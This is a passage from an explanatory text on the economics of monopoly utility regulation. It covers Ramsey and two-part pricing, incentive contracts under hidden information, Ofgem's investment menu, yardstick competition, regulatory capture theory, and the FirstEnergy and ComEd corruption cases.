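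Vogelsang (1991), in *A Non-Bayesian Incentive Mechanism Using Two-Part Tariffs*, considers two-part tariffs distinctly better than Ramsey prices. He thinks most customers of electricity, gas and water companies in rich countries will stay connected, but that price may still keep some poor people from connecting, as it does in developing countries. Equal fixed charges also make up a larger share of a small user's bill, so they answer the objection about captive customers better than the one about poor customers.

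### Does one group subsidize another?

The economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed a test for cross-subsidy in 1975. Under this test, no group of customers should pay more than it would cost to serve that group alone, and every group should pay at least the extra cost of serving it. If the firm exactly breaks even, prices that meet the first condition for every group also meet the second.

Under Ramsey prices, the first group in the example pays $160 for its 40 units, which is less than the $180 it would cost to serve that group alone ($100 for the network and $80 to supply the units). The second group also pays $160, which is more than the $140 its 70 units add to the firm's costs. The prices therefore pass both tests. The first group benefits from sharing the network, because a firm that served only that group would have to charge about $4.71 per unit to break even, rather than $4.

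Passing the test shows that neither group would do better with its own network, but it doesn't settle what is fair. Any division of the $100 would pass here, even if the first group paid all of it, because either group alone would need the whole network. The test becomes stricter when a group has a cheaper option. If somebody could build a $60 network for the first group alone, serving that group would cost $140, and the present prices would fail.

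A rival could then take the first group's business. The original firm could not recover its $100 fixed cost from the second group at any price, since it could collect at most about $46 toward it. Netz calls this kind of entry cream-skimming and gives the example of MCI, an American telephone company that tried to enter only the long-distance market. AT&T, the incumbent, had been using its long-distance revenue to keep the price of local calls well below cost. A rival may succeed even if its marginal costs are higher than the incumbent's, as long as they are below the incumbent's inflated price. A commission that approves unequal prices may therefore also have to limit entry.

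### When is a price difference unlawful?

American law limits how differently a utility may treat its customers. Joskow reports that its prices must be "just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory". Because the utility has to serve every eligible customer at the approved prices, it can't quietly offer one factory a better deal than a competing factory.

The word "unduly" allows some differences in price. A factory that takes electricity directly from a high-voltage line may cost less to serve than a household, and a lower price for the factory reflects that. Ramsey prices are harder to defend because they differ with demand rather than cost. Both groups in the example cost $2 per unit to serve, but one pays $4.00 and the other $2.29. A commission could argue that the lower price benefits the first group too, since it would have to pay $4.71 without the $20 that the second group contributes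 toward fixed costs. That argument would not justify charging two similar households different prices because one of them has a friend at the company. Where a difference helps one group at the other's expense, the commission has to judge whether the reason for it is good enough.

### Finding the prices without knowing demand

To calculate Ramsey prices, a regulator must know the marginal cost of serving each group and how strongly each group's demand responds to price. If the commission in the example confused the two groups' elasticities, it would set the higher price for the wrong group, and the firm would collect only about $61 toward its fixed cost of $100.

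Vogelsang and Finsinger (1979), in *A Regulatory Adjustment Process for Optimal Pricing by Multiproduct Monopoly Firms*, proposed a way for the regulator to manage without this knowledge. Each year the firm may choose any prices that satisfy one condition:

Sum of (new price × last year's sales) ≤ last year's total cost

The regulator needs only past sales and costs, which it can read from the firm's books. The firm keeps any profit it earns that year at the new prices.

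Suppose the firm in the example starts with the uniform price of $3.28, selling 44 units to the first group and 34 to the second at a total cost of about $256. It may now choose any pair of prices at which those sales would bring in no more than $256. If it lowers the second group's price, it can raise the first group's. Making both changes is profitable because the second group buys many more units while the first buys only slightly fewer. The table shows what happens if the firm maximizes its profit each year without looking ahead.

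| Year | First group's price | Second group's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3.28 | $3.28 | 78 | $0 |
| 1 | $3.73 | $2.69 | 92 | $6.60 |
| 2 | $3.85 | $2.46 | 101 | $3.40 |
| 3 | $3.91 | $2.36 | 106 | $1.20 |
| Eventually | $4.00 | $2.29 | 110 | $0 |

The condition makes the firm return each year's profit through lower prices the next year. Customers as a whole can then buy what they bought before for less, so the firm can earn a new profit only by finding prices that increase the combined gain to customers and itself. Once it reaches the Ramsey prices, it can find no further improvement. Vogelsang and Finsinger (1978) joked in their working paper that regulatory commissions should fire their economists and that firms would then find it profitable to hire them.

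The rule resembles a cap on the firm's average price, weighted by last year's sales. It works best when costs and demand stay the same from year to year. If wages rise sharply, the firm must base its prices on last year's lower costs and may lose money.

### A firm that looks ahead

In the table, the firm treats last year's costs as given. But this year's costs determine what it may charge next year, so a firm that plans ahead may want them higher. Sappington (1980), in *Strategic Firm Behavior under a Dynamic Regulatory Adjustment Process*, showed that such a firm can raise its long-run profit by deliberately wasting money, using an inefficient mix of inputs, or spending too much on research or on stimulating demand.

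Waste can be profitable because the firm may collect the resulting price increase on more units than it sold in the year of the waste. For example, suppose a network with the same costs but only one price charges $8, sells 30 units and spends $160. Buyers will take 5 more units for every dollar it cuts from the price. The regulator announces that the rule will start next year. If the firm does nothing, it may charge $160/30, or $5.33, next year. If it wastes $30 this year, its cost rises to $190 and it may charge $6.33. Each dollar of waste raises next year's price by a thirtieth of a dollar, but the firm collects the increase on about 38 units instead of 30.

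The firm's profit next year is $66 instead of $44, and prices fall more slowly after that. The $30 of waste brings in about $36 of extra profit, worth about $33 today at 5 percent interest. A firm that cares less about the future has less reason to waste money, and Sappington found that the amount of waste also depends on the allowed return on capital and on what the firm knows about the regulator's plans. Under conditions he considered reasonable, the combined gain of customers and the firm could fall well below what it would have been without regulation.

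Vogelsang's 1991 proposal removes part of this incentive by adding a fixed charge. The firm chooses its price per unit, and the fixed charges add up to last year's total cost minus what last year's sales would have brought in at the new price. A firm that wastes a dollar recovers that dollar in fixed charges a year later, however many units it sells. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, so waste loses money, and the price per unit gradually falls to marginal cost. This holds if the number of customers stays the same, but waste may become profitable again if customers can leave or join in response to the charges.

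## How much can a regulator achieve when the firm knows more than it does?

A regulator that knows less than the firm can still get the firm to produce efficiently, but only by letting it keep some extra profit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing more than the regulator. The regulator can reduce the rent by accepting some inefficiency. Since the late 1970s, economists have worked out how much inefficiency is worth accepting and what kind of contract achieves it.

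Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, call a firm that knows more than its regulator an "informational monopoly". The term distinguishes it from a natural monopoly, which owes its position to its costs, although a utility is usually both.

### Hidden costs and hidden effort

When a water company spends £2 million, the regulator can't easily tell whether it had to. The company's district may be hilly, which makes pumping expensive, or its managers may have been careless. Economists call the problem adverse selection when the company knows that its district is cheap to serve and the regulator doesn't, and moral hazard when the regulator can't see how hard the managers try to save money.

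*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow, 2014) explains that these problems call for opposite remedies. If the regulator reimburses whatever the company spends, the company gains nothing by pretending its district is hilly, but its managers have no reason to economize. A price fixed forever gives managers a reason to economize, but it has to be high enough to cover costs in a hilly district, because the regulator can't risk the company being unable to provide the service. A company in a flat district then keeps the difference. A price cap with regular reviews falls between these extremes.

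### Giving the firm the whole gain

In 1979, Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed a scheme for a regulator that knows demand but not costs. The firm chooses its price, and the government pays it a subsidy equal to the buyers' gain at that price.

In the earlier network example, the firm spends 100 plus 2 per unit and, if unregulated, earns 80 by charging 8. Under Loeb and Magat's scheme, it would also receive a subsidy of 90 at that price, for a total of 170. At a price of 4, it would break even on sales and receive a subsidy of 250. At a price of 2, it would lose 100 on sales but receive 360, for a total of 260. The firm therefore chooses the efficient price of 2, even though the regulator never learned its costs. The scheme works because it makes the firm's profit equal to the total gain to society.

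As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) points out, the scheme also gives that whole gain to the firm. This is acceptable only if the government doesn't care who benefits and can raise the subsidy without distorting the economy. If raising each unit of tax revenue does 0.25 units of damage elsewhere, raising a subsidy of 360 does 90 units of damage. The total gain then falls from 260 to 170, the same as if the government had left the monopolist alone.

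The regulator could charge the firm a fee to get some of the money back. If the regulator knew the marginal cost was 2, it could set the fee at 260. But suppose the marginal cost might also be 4. A firm with that cost can earn at most 150 under the scheme, so it would refuse any higher fee and customers would have no service. With a fee of 150, a firm whose marginal cost is 2 keeps 110.

### Paying for the truth

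The regulator could also ask the firm what its costs are. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how it should use the answer. In their model, the regulator can't check the firm's costs, even afterwards, but it has some idea of how likely each possible cost is. It announces in advance the price and subsidy it will set for each cost the firm might report. It values both the buyers' gain and the firm's profit, though it may give profit less weight.

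Suppose marginal costs of 2 and 4 are equally likely, and the regulator sets the price equal to the reported marginal cost and pays a subsidy of 100 for the network. A firm with a marginal cost of 2 would then report 4. It would sell 50 units at 4, collect 200 from customers and 100 from the government, and spend 200 on production and the network, for a profit of 100. A truthful report of 2 would earn it no profit, so to get one the regulator must raise the subsidy for that report to at least 200.

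The size of this rent depends on the other report. By claiming a marginal cost of 4, the cheap firm gains 2 on every unit it then sells. The regulator can make the claim less attractive by reducing those sales, which means setting a higher price after a report of 4. If it gives profit half the weight of the buyers' gain, its best choice is a price of 5:

| | Marginal cost 2 reported | Marginal cost 4 reported |
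|---|---|---|
| Efficient prices | Price 2, subsidy 200 | Price 4, subsidy 100 |
| Regulator's best plan | Price 2, subsidy 190 | Price 5, subsidy 55 |

At a price of 5 the firm sells 45 units, so a false report is worth 90 to a low-cost firm instead of 100, and the regulator can cut the subsidy for a report of 2 by 10. If the marginal cost really is 4, some people who would have paid more than 4 go without, and society loses 2.5. Buyers also pay the subsidy through their taxes, so they gain 10 if the marginal cost is 2 and lose 2.5 if it is 4.

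The plan works only if the regulator can commit to a price it knows to be too high. Once the firm has truthfully reported a cost of 4, both sides could do better by agreeing on a price of 4. But if the firm expected that, reporting 4 would again be worth 100 to a low-cost firm, and the regulator would have to pay the higher rate for a truthful report.

By the revelation principle, if a regulator can achieve an outcome when the firm responds strategically to its rules, it can achieve the same outcome with rules under which the firm does best to report the truth. The regulator would therefore gain nothing from a more elaborate exchange with the firm.

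Most utility commissions can't pay subsidies. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, analyze Baron and Myerson's problem under this restriction and give conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. In the example, a firm with a marginal cost of 4 needs a price of about 6.76 to break even. A cap at that level gives buyers a gain of 131 whatever the firm's costs are. A cap of 4 gives them 250 if the marginal cost is 2 and nothing if it is 4, because the firm then shuts down. If the two costs are equally likely, the higher cap is slightly better for buyers. If the probability that the marginal cost is 2 rises to 80 percent, the lower cap is better, giving them 200 on average. Amador and Bagwell find that it can be optimal to set a cap that excludes high-cost firms, but few commissions would risk shutting down a city's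 water supply.

The firm may also know more about demand than the regulator. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) finds that this does no harm if marginal cost rises with output, because the regulator can induce the firm to use its knowledge entirely in the public interest. If marginal cost falls with output, the regulator gets no benefit from that knowledge and sets one price regardless of demand. This is because a firm with many customers gains more from a higher price than a firm with few, so the regulator can reward a report of strong demand with a higher price but not a lower one. When marginal cost falls with output, however, strong demand calls for a lower price.

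### When effort is hidden too

The firm in Baron and Myerson's model can't change its costs. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) let managers reduce costs by working harder, and assumed that the regulator sees what the firm spends but not how much the managers' effort affected it. That is closer to the position of a commission with audited accounts.

Suppose a government needs one waterworks built, and all amounts are in millions of pounds. The firm's cost is β − e, where β (beta) is what the job would cost without any effort and e is the managers' effort. The managers need e²/2 in compensation because effort is unpleasant. β is 2 for a cheap firm and 2.5 for a costly one, and the government thinks the two are equally likely. Each pound of public money costs society £1.25, because taxes distort other markets. The extra £0.25 is called the shadow cost of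 public funds.

A fully informed government would ask either firm for an effort of e = 1, because at that level the last bit of effort saves as much money as it takes to compensate the managers for it. The cheap firm would then spend 1 and the costly firm 1.5, and each would receive another 0.5 for its effort.

A government that can't tell the firms apart might offer to pay 2 to any firm that delivers the job at an accounting cost of 1.5. The costly firm accepts and just breaks even. The cheap firm can reach a cost of 1.5 with an effort of 0.5, which costs its managers 0.125. Since it receives the same 0.5 above its accounting cost, it keeps a rent of 0.375. The government can get the cheap firm to work at full effort, but only by offering a separate contract that lets it keep this rent.

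The rent depends on how much effort the government asks of the costly firm. If that effort is e, the cheap firm can imitate it with an effort of e − 0.5, so its rent is:

e²/2 − (e − 0.5)²/2 = 0.5e − 0.125

Reducing effort, e, from 1 to 0.9 lowers the rent from 0.375 to 0.325. It also wastes 0.005, because the costly firm spends 0.1 more while its managers are spared effort worth only 0.095. The waste is a tenth of the reduction in rent, but their effects on society are closer than that ratio suggests. The waste is a complete loss, whereas the rent moves from taxpayers to managers and costs society only the 0.25 of tax damage on each pound. These effects balance at the margin when effort is 0.9, so reducing it further would waste more than it saved.

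With a probability p that the firm is cheap and a difference of Δ between the two values of β, the best effort to ask of the costly firm is:

e = 1 − [0.25/1.25] × [p/(1 − p)] × Δ

Here p and Δ are both 0.5, so the government asks the costly firm for an effort of 0.9. If the firm were cheap with a probability of 80 percent, that effort would be 0.6 and the cheap firm's rent would fall to 0.175. The government would accept much more waste from the costly firm because it would rarely meet one. It asks the cheap firm for full effort whatever the probability, because no firm would want to pretend to be cheaper than it is.

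### A menu of two contracts

The government can reach this result without asking the firm anything. It offers two contracts and lets the firm choose:

- Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives 1.825 and keeps whatever it doesn't spend.
- Under a cost-sharing contract, the government reimburses the firm's cost and adds 0.405 if the cost is 1.6. The firm bears 90 percent of any overrun above 1.6, and the government takes all the savings below it.

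The low-cost firm spends 1 under the fixed-price contract, and its effort costs it another 0.5, so it keeps 0.325. It could earn the same 0.325 under the cost-sharing contract with an effort of 0.4, so a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it prefer the fixed price. The high-cost firm would lose 0.175 under the fixed price even at full effort, so it takes the cost-sharing contract, puts in an effort of 0.9 and breaks even. The government learns from the choice which kind of firm it has.

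The treatment of savings below 1.6 matters. If the firm could keep 90 percent of them, the cheap firm would work harder under the cost-sharing contract and earn 0.45 there, and the fixed price would have to rise to match. With only two possible firms, the government avoids this by refusing to reward any cost below the target. When costs can take any value in a range, as Laffont and Tirole showed, a menu of simple linear contracts is enough. Each has the form:

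Payment = a + (1 − b) × cost

Here b is the share of a saving that the firm keeps. The firm with the lowest costs chooses a fixed-price contract, where b is 1. Firms with higher costs choose a smaller b and a smaller fixed payment a, and the firm with the highest costs earns no rent.

The next table compares the menu with simpler policies. The cost to society includes the tax damage and the managers' effort.

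| Policy | Effort (cheap firm, costly firm) | Cheap firm's rent | Average payment | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburse all costs | 0, 0 | 0 | 2.250 | 2.813 |
| One fixed price of 2 | 1, 1 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 2.250 |
| Menu with full effort from both | 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1.938 | 2.234 |
| Best menu | 1, 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.915 | 2.231 |
| Full information | 1, 1 | 0 | 1.750 | 2.188 |

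The single fixed price provides nearly all the improvement over reimbursing costs. The best menu closes only 30 percent of the remaining gap between the fixed price and full information. The menu matters more to taxpayers than to society as a whole, because it reduces the average payment by £85,000. Different numbers would change these proportions. A single fixed price does worse when the regulator is very unsure about the firm's costs, because the regulator must pay every firm enough to cover the highest possible costs.

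### Ofgem's menu for new investment

According to Joskow, regulators usually offer a firm one contract rather than a menu. The most direct use of Laffont and Tirole's idea that he had seen was a menu that Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, introduced in 2004. The fourteen local electricity distribution companies had asked to invest, on average, over 50 percent more than Ofgem had approved for the previous five years. Ofgem's engineering consultants thought the companies needed less than they had requested, and Ofgem had no statistical method good enough to decide who was right.

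Ofgem therefore let each company choose its own forecast, measured against a consultants' estimate of 100. A company that chose 100 received an allowance of 105 and a bonus of 2.5, and it kept 40 percent of any underspending or bore 40 percent of any overspending. A company that chose 140 received an allowance of only 115, paid a penalty of 2.4, and kept or bore 20 percent of any difference. The table shows what a company gained or lost under three of the nine choices.

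| Actual spending | Chose 100 | Chose 120 | Chose 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.5 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| 120 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | −7.4 |

In every row, the company does best when its forecast matches what it actually spends. A company that expects to spend 120 loses by claiming 140, even though that would bring it a larger allowance. One that can manage on 100 earns the most by forecasting 100, and that extra income is its information rent.

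The menu applied only to investment. Companies bore the full difference between their actual and allowed running costs, at least in principle, so a pound of overspending on repairs cost them a pound. If they could book the repair as investment, that pound cost them only 20 to 40 pence, and they might recover part of it after the next review. Ofgem had to write stricter accounting rules to stop companies from booking repairs as investment.

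Regulators had also used menus elsewhere. The company that balanced supply and demand on the British grid had a choice of incentive schemes, and in the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission let American local telephone companies choose between a looser price cap with more profit sharing and a stricter cap with less sharing. Joskow suspects that ordinary negotiations between a regulator and a firm often work like an informal menu, but outsiders see only the contract the two sides agree on.

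Contracts that share gains are much older than the theory. From 1855, English gas companies that raised their prices above a base level had to reduce their dividends, and from 1867 they could also pay higher dividends if they cut prices. American economists studied these sliding scales in the early twentieth century but decided they did not suit electricity and telephones well, where demand and technology were changing too fast.

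### A regulator that can't put odds on costs

To calculate the best menu, the regulator needs to know how likely each possible cost is. In an unfamiliar industry, it may have no good basis for judging this. In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2025) consider a regulator that knows only the highest value any consumer could place on the good. It doesn't know the firm's costs or how many people would buy at each price.

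Guo and Shmaya evaluate each policy by its regret, the difference between what the regulator would have achieved with full information and what it achieves without it. The best policy is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. They explain in an earlier draft (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) that choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome wouldn't help, because in the worst case the good costs more than anybody would pay for it and no policy can achieve anything.

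Suppose each customer wants one unit, nobody values it at more than $100, and the regulator cares only about consumers. If the regulator caps the price at $30, and it turns out that everyone values the good at $100 and each unit costs the firm $30 to supply, the firm gains nothing by producing and may stay out. Each consumer then loses a possible gain of $70. If the regulator instead caps the price at $80 and production turns out to cost nothing, the firm charges $80, and each consumer misses out on $80 that a fully informed regulator would have secured.

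For a cap of k, these two cases give regrets of 100 − k and k. A cap of $50 makes the larger of the two as small as possible. The regulator should therefore cap the price at half the highest value, which leaves a worst-case regret of the same amount per potential customer. Guo and Shmaya prove that taxes and subsidies can't improve on this. Under any policy, there is a maximum amount the firm can collect per customer, and the same two cases apply to that amount. The published version states the rule as a limit on the firm's average revenue, which a price cap can implement.

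A regulator that also values profit should be more generous to the firm. If it counts a dollar of profit as half a dollar of consumers' gain, the cap rises to two-thirds of the highest value, and the worst-case regret falls to one-third of that value. The regulator also offers a limited subsidy for low prices. If it counts profit and consumers' gain equally, it no longer needs to hold down the price. It should instead subsidize each unit to encourage production, up to a limit on the total subsidy. Its worst-case regret is then about 21 percent of the highest value.

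The guarantee is weak compared with what a better-informed regulator can do. In the network example, nobody would pay more than 14, so the rule caps the price at 7, compared with an unregulated price of 8. Buyers gain 122.5 under the cap, 90 without regulation and 250 at the average-cost price of 4. The rule protects against a disastrous mistake, but a regulator with even rough estimates of the firm's costs should use them.

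### What the firm's choice reveals

A firm reveals its costs when it picks a contract from a menu, and most regulators will deal with the same firm again, so the ratchet effect arises here as it does under price caps. In 1985, Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analyzed the effect as a contracting problem between an informed firm and a regulator that can't promise to ignore what it learns.

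Suppose the government in the waterworks example needs a second, identical job the following year. If the cheap firm takes the fixed price of 1.825 in the first year, it earns 0.325, but the government then knows its costs and offers it only 1.5 for the second job. If it poses as a costly firm, it still earns 0.325 in the first year. In the second year, the government believes the firm is costly and offers it 2 for reaching a cost of 1.5, which earns the firm another 0.375.

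To get an honest choice in the first year, the government has to add that 0.375 to the fixed price, which brings it to 2.2. But the costly firm can do the job for 2, including its effort, so it would now take the fixed price too. It would earn 0.2 and turn down the second job, which economists call "take the money and run". Both firms would choose the same contract, so the government couldn't tell them apart.

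The government could still separate them by asking the high-cost firm for less effort in the first year. The low-cost firm would then earn less by posing as high-cost, so the fixed price wouldn't have to be as high. But the government would have to cut the effort it asks for to 0.5, compared with 0.9 when there is only one job, before the high-cost firm no longer wanted the fixed price. A regulator that can't commit therefore has to choose between learning slowly and accepting a lot of waste.

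The same fear can discourage investment. As Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) explains, firms may spend too little on technology that reduces costs if they expect the regulator to observe the savings and tighten the price cap.

Joskow reports that British electricity companies appear to have saved the most in the early years of each price cap and made less effort as the next review approached. Ofgem responded by promising that companies could keep the benefit of a saving for five years, whenever they made it. It adopted a formula to do this for investment, but in 2004 its records of running costs weren't yet reliable enough for a similar one.

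### Checking the firm's report

An audit can reduce the firm's rent by making a false report risky. David Baron and David Besanko modeled this in 1984, with a regulator that can audit the firm after it reports its costs but doesn't always discover the true costs.

In Baron and Myerson's example, a firm with a marginal cost of 2 gains 90 by reporting 4. Suppose the regulator audits one in five of the firms that report 4, an audit uncovers a false report half the time, and the fine is 300. The expected fine for a false report is then 30, which reduces the firm's gain to 60. The regulator can therefore cut the subsidy for an honest report of 2 from 190 to 160. It doesn't need to audit firms that report 2, because no firm gains by falsely reporting 2.

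On this reasoning, a large enough fine would make even very rare audits sufficient. In practice, a firm can't pay more than it has, and auditors make mistakes. If one audit in twenty wrongly condemned an honest firm, a firm whose marginal cost really was 4 would expect to lose 3 in fines. The regulator would have to add 3 to the firm's subsidy to keep it in business, and a larger fine would increase that amount.

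Audits also help more with hidden costs than with hidden effort. If managers couldn't affect costs, a perfect audit would solve the problem, since the regulator could set the price equal to the audited cost. But an audit can't show how much the firm would have saved if its managers had tried harder to cut costs.

### Comparing one firm with another

A regulator can use the costs of similar firms to judge how low a firm's own costs might have been. In 1985, Andrei Shleifer proposed that a regulator set each firm's price based on the costs of the others, a method called yardstick competition. It can be applied to firms that don't compete for customers, such as gas companies in different cities.

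Suppose ten identical companies each spend £100 per customer, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other nine. If one company cuts its cost to £90, its price stays at £100 and it keeps the £10 difference. The others' prices fall to about £98.90, so they have to find savings too. Because a company's own costs don't affect its price, it has the same incentive to cut them as it would under a fixed price. As all the companies reduce their costs to the efficient level, their prices fall too, and customers receive the savings. In theory, the regulator can achieve this without knowing anything about the technology.

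The scheme depends on the firms being comparable. If one company serves a mountainous region where even an efficient firm needs £120 per customer, a price of £100 will bankrupt it. If the regulator raises every price to £120 to prevent that, the other nine keep £20 per customer. Regulators therefore use statistics to adjust for differences such as population density, and then compare each company with what an efficient one would spend in the same conditions. Companies can dispute each adjustment, and a wasteful company has an incentive to claim that its region is unusual. With only a few firms to compare, the regulator may not be able to tell from the data whether the claim is true.

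Companies can also defeat the comparison by cooperating. If all ten agree to keep their costs at £100, each receives £100 and none has to work harder. Joint ownership also weakens the incentive to cut costs. Britain had fourteen electricity distribution companies in the early 2000s, but they belonged to only seven groups. When one company in a group cut its costs, it lowered the cost benchmark for its sister company.

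A regulator that oversees only one firm has no others to compare it with. It can measure the firm against its own past performance, which brings back the ratchet effect, or hire engineers to estimate what the work should cost. Ofgem relied on engineers to assess investment even though it had fourteen companies to compare.

### When some of the work can't be measured

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator wants the firm's effort only to lower costs. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks, a strong reward for one can do harm if the others are hard to measure.

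Suppose the managers of a water company have ten days a month to divide between two tasks. A day spent negotiating with suppliers saves £2,000, which appears in the accounts. A day spent inspecting the pipes prevents £3,000 of damage, but that damage would have happened years later, and nobody could have traced it to a missed inspection. If the regulator fixes the price of water, the company keeps the £2,000 and gets nothing for the inspections, so the managers spend all ten days negotiating. Society then gains £20,000 a month instead of the £30,000 it would have gained from ten days of inspections.

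Letting the company keep only half of its savings doesn't change this, because £1,000 a day is still more than nothing. If the company keeps none, its managers have no financial reason to prefer either task, and they may be willing to inspect the pipes because the regulator or their own professional standards require it. They may also do less work overall. How strong the incentive should be depends on how much the unmeasured work matters and how readily people do it without a reward. Where it matters a lot, paying a flat salary or reimbursing costs can be better than paying for results, even though both look wasteful in the waterworks example.

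Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the tasks to different people. The company could pay its purchasing staff by results and its pipe inspectors a salary, so that no one has to choose between the two jobs. A regulator can't always arrange this, because the company decides how to divide its budget between the two.

Another solution is to measure more of what the company does, as Ofgem did with power cuts. Joskow cites research in which considering quality along with cost significantly changed the efficiency ranking of electricity companies, so a company that had looked efficient may have been providing a worse service. Ofgem also reserved the right to take back savings on investment if a company had made them by cutting service. To use that power, it has to judge each case after the fact, which Joskow compares to the prudence reviews of American commissions.

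## What keeps a regulator loyal to the public and true to its promises?

A price cap or a menu of contracts helps the public only if the regulator works for the public and keeps its word. A regulator may instead come to serve the company it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. It may also cut prices below what it promised the company once investors have paid for the network. Some regulators keep protecting a company from rivals long after competition has become possible.

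### How a small group outbids a large one

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He started from how little each voter has at stake. When the utility in the earlier example builds a plant instead of signing the cheaper contract, its customers pay an extra $3 million a year and its owner gains $2 million. With a million customers, each loses $3 a year, too little to justify an evening reading a rate filing. The owner can spend most of the $2 million a year on lawyers, lobbyists and campaign contributions and still come out ahead. A politician who refuses the owner therefore faces determined opposition, with little support from customers to offset it.

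Stigler thought industries would usually ask for control over entry rather than cash, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, but by his account the industry would have been just as content with $2.5 billion in cash if it could have kept newcomers from sharing it.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. In the early 1930s, every state limited how much a truck could weigh. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the railroads' average haul was long (so that trucks competed with them less), and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Better roads can carry heavier trucks, so part of the pattern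 also fits a regulator that cares about the public. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station and only 7,000 if it served two or more, and concern about road damage can't explain that difference. His evidence on licensed occupations was weaker, and he admitted that more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

In 1976, Sam Peltzman turned the argument into a model of a regulator that tries to maximize its political support. The industry gives more support when profits rise, and buyers give less when prices rise. In the earlier network example, the unregulated price is 8. Cutting it to 7 reduces the firm's profit by only 5 and raises buyers' gain by 32.5, while a cut from 5 to 4 reduces profit by 35 and raises their gain by 47.5. If profit wins the regulator twice as much support as an equal gain to buyers, it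 gets the most support by setting a price of 6. Only a regulator that gets no support from buyers would leave the price at 8. Peltzman therefore expected the industry to get less than it wanted, even from a regulator that favored it.

Peltzman has since moved further from Stigler's claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that rules may do good on balance and still protect established firms. For example, drug safety tests and the American banking reforms of 2010 impose costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones.

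### What the firm pays the regulator to hide

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, asked what a regulator could trade for personal gain. In their model, a legislature hires an agency to investigate a firm's costs, and the agency sometimes finds proof that those costs are low. The agency can hide this proof but can't forge it.

In the waterworks example, a low-cost firm keeps its rent of £325,000 only as long as the government doesn't know its costs. It would therefore pay an official up to that much to stay silent, perhaps through a well-paid job later. The legislature can reward the agency for evidence, but the reward has to match the firm's offer. It can also reduce the rent, so that the firm would pay less for silence. Asking a high-cost firm for an effort of 0.6 instead of 0.9 cuts a low-cost firm's rent to £175,000, but it wastes another £75,000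 whenever the firm does have high costs. Reimbursing all costs eliminates the rent.

The danger of capture is thus a reason to give the firm weaker incentives than a loyal regulator would choose. Similarly, a legislature may prefer a uniform price to Ramsey prices because a uniform price gives customer groups less to gain from influencing the agency. According to a summary, *The politics of government decision-making* rejects the view that the agency serves whichever group would pay the most. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ill informed.

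### Ohio and Illinois

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, has admitted funding a $60 million schem​e that secured a bailout for two nuclear plants. WTOP News' *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026) reports that Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, got allies elected, gained power, passed the bailout as House Bill 6, and then ran a dirty-tricks campaign against a referendum to repeal it. Reports put the bailout at $1 billion or $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and he is serving 20 years. The company paid $230 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors. Because a statute provided the money for the plants, even a commission loyal to the public could not have refused it in a rate case.

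Prosecutors say the company corrupted the commission too. In January 2019, it paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, who soon became the commission's chair and helped draft the bailout. Lawyers for the former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and a former senior vice president, Michael Dowling, call the payment a legal settlement meant for Randazzo's clients and say he stole it. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024. The two executives' trial ended in a hung jury in March 2026, and WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026) reports that a grand jury has since indicted them on a combined 22 counts. They also face federal charges. Investors are suing the company for hiding the campaign, and WOWO's *JobsOhio Board Chairman Josh Rubin to Be Deposed in FirstEnergy Civil Lawsuit* describes lawyers still taking testimony for that case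 in the autumn.

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which distributes electricity around Chicago, paid $1.3 million over eight years to five allies of Michael Madigan, then speaker of the Illinois House. ComEd's lobbyists hired the men as subcontractors who did no work, according to Shaw Local's *7th Circuit orders release, new trial for two ‘ComEd Four’ defendants* (2026). A jury convicted Madigan in 2025, and he is serving seven and a half years. An appeals court upheld the verdict in April 2026, finding that he had used his power to obtain over $3 million in benefits for his allies, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds former Illinois House Speaker Michael Madigan's corruption conviction* (2026). Law360's *Madigan Asks Supreme Court To Review His Bribery Verdict* reports that he has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case.

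The same appeals court overturned the convictions of two people who ran ComEd's side of the arrangement, former chief executive Anne Pramaggiore and lobbyist Michael McClain, because the Supreme Court had narrowed the federal bribery law after their trial. The judges stressed that they were not calling the two innocent. In August, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to retry them, and the judge suggested February 2027 for a possible trial, according to CBS News' *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026).

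According to CBS News' *Madigan's high-powered appeals team urges 7th Circuit to overturn former speaker's conviction*, Madigan's lawyers reply that he often blocked ComEd's proposals and that his deputies reduced its demands over months of negotiation. This defense doesn't rule out a corrupt bargain, because a politician can sell a favor and still negotiate its size, much as Peltzman's regulator keeps the price below the monopoly level.

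### Proving capture

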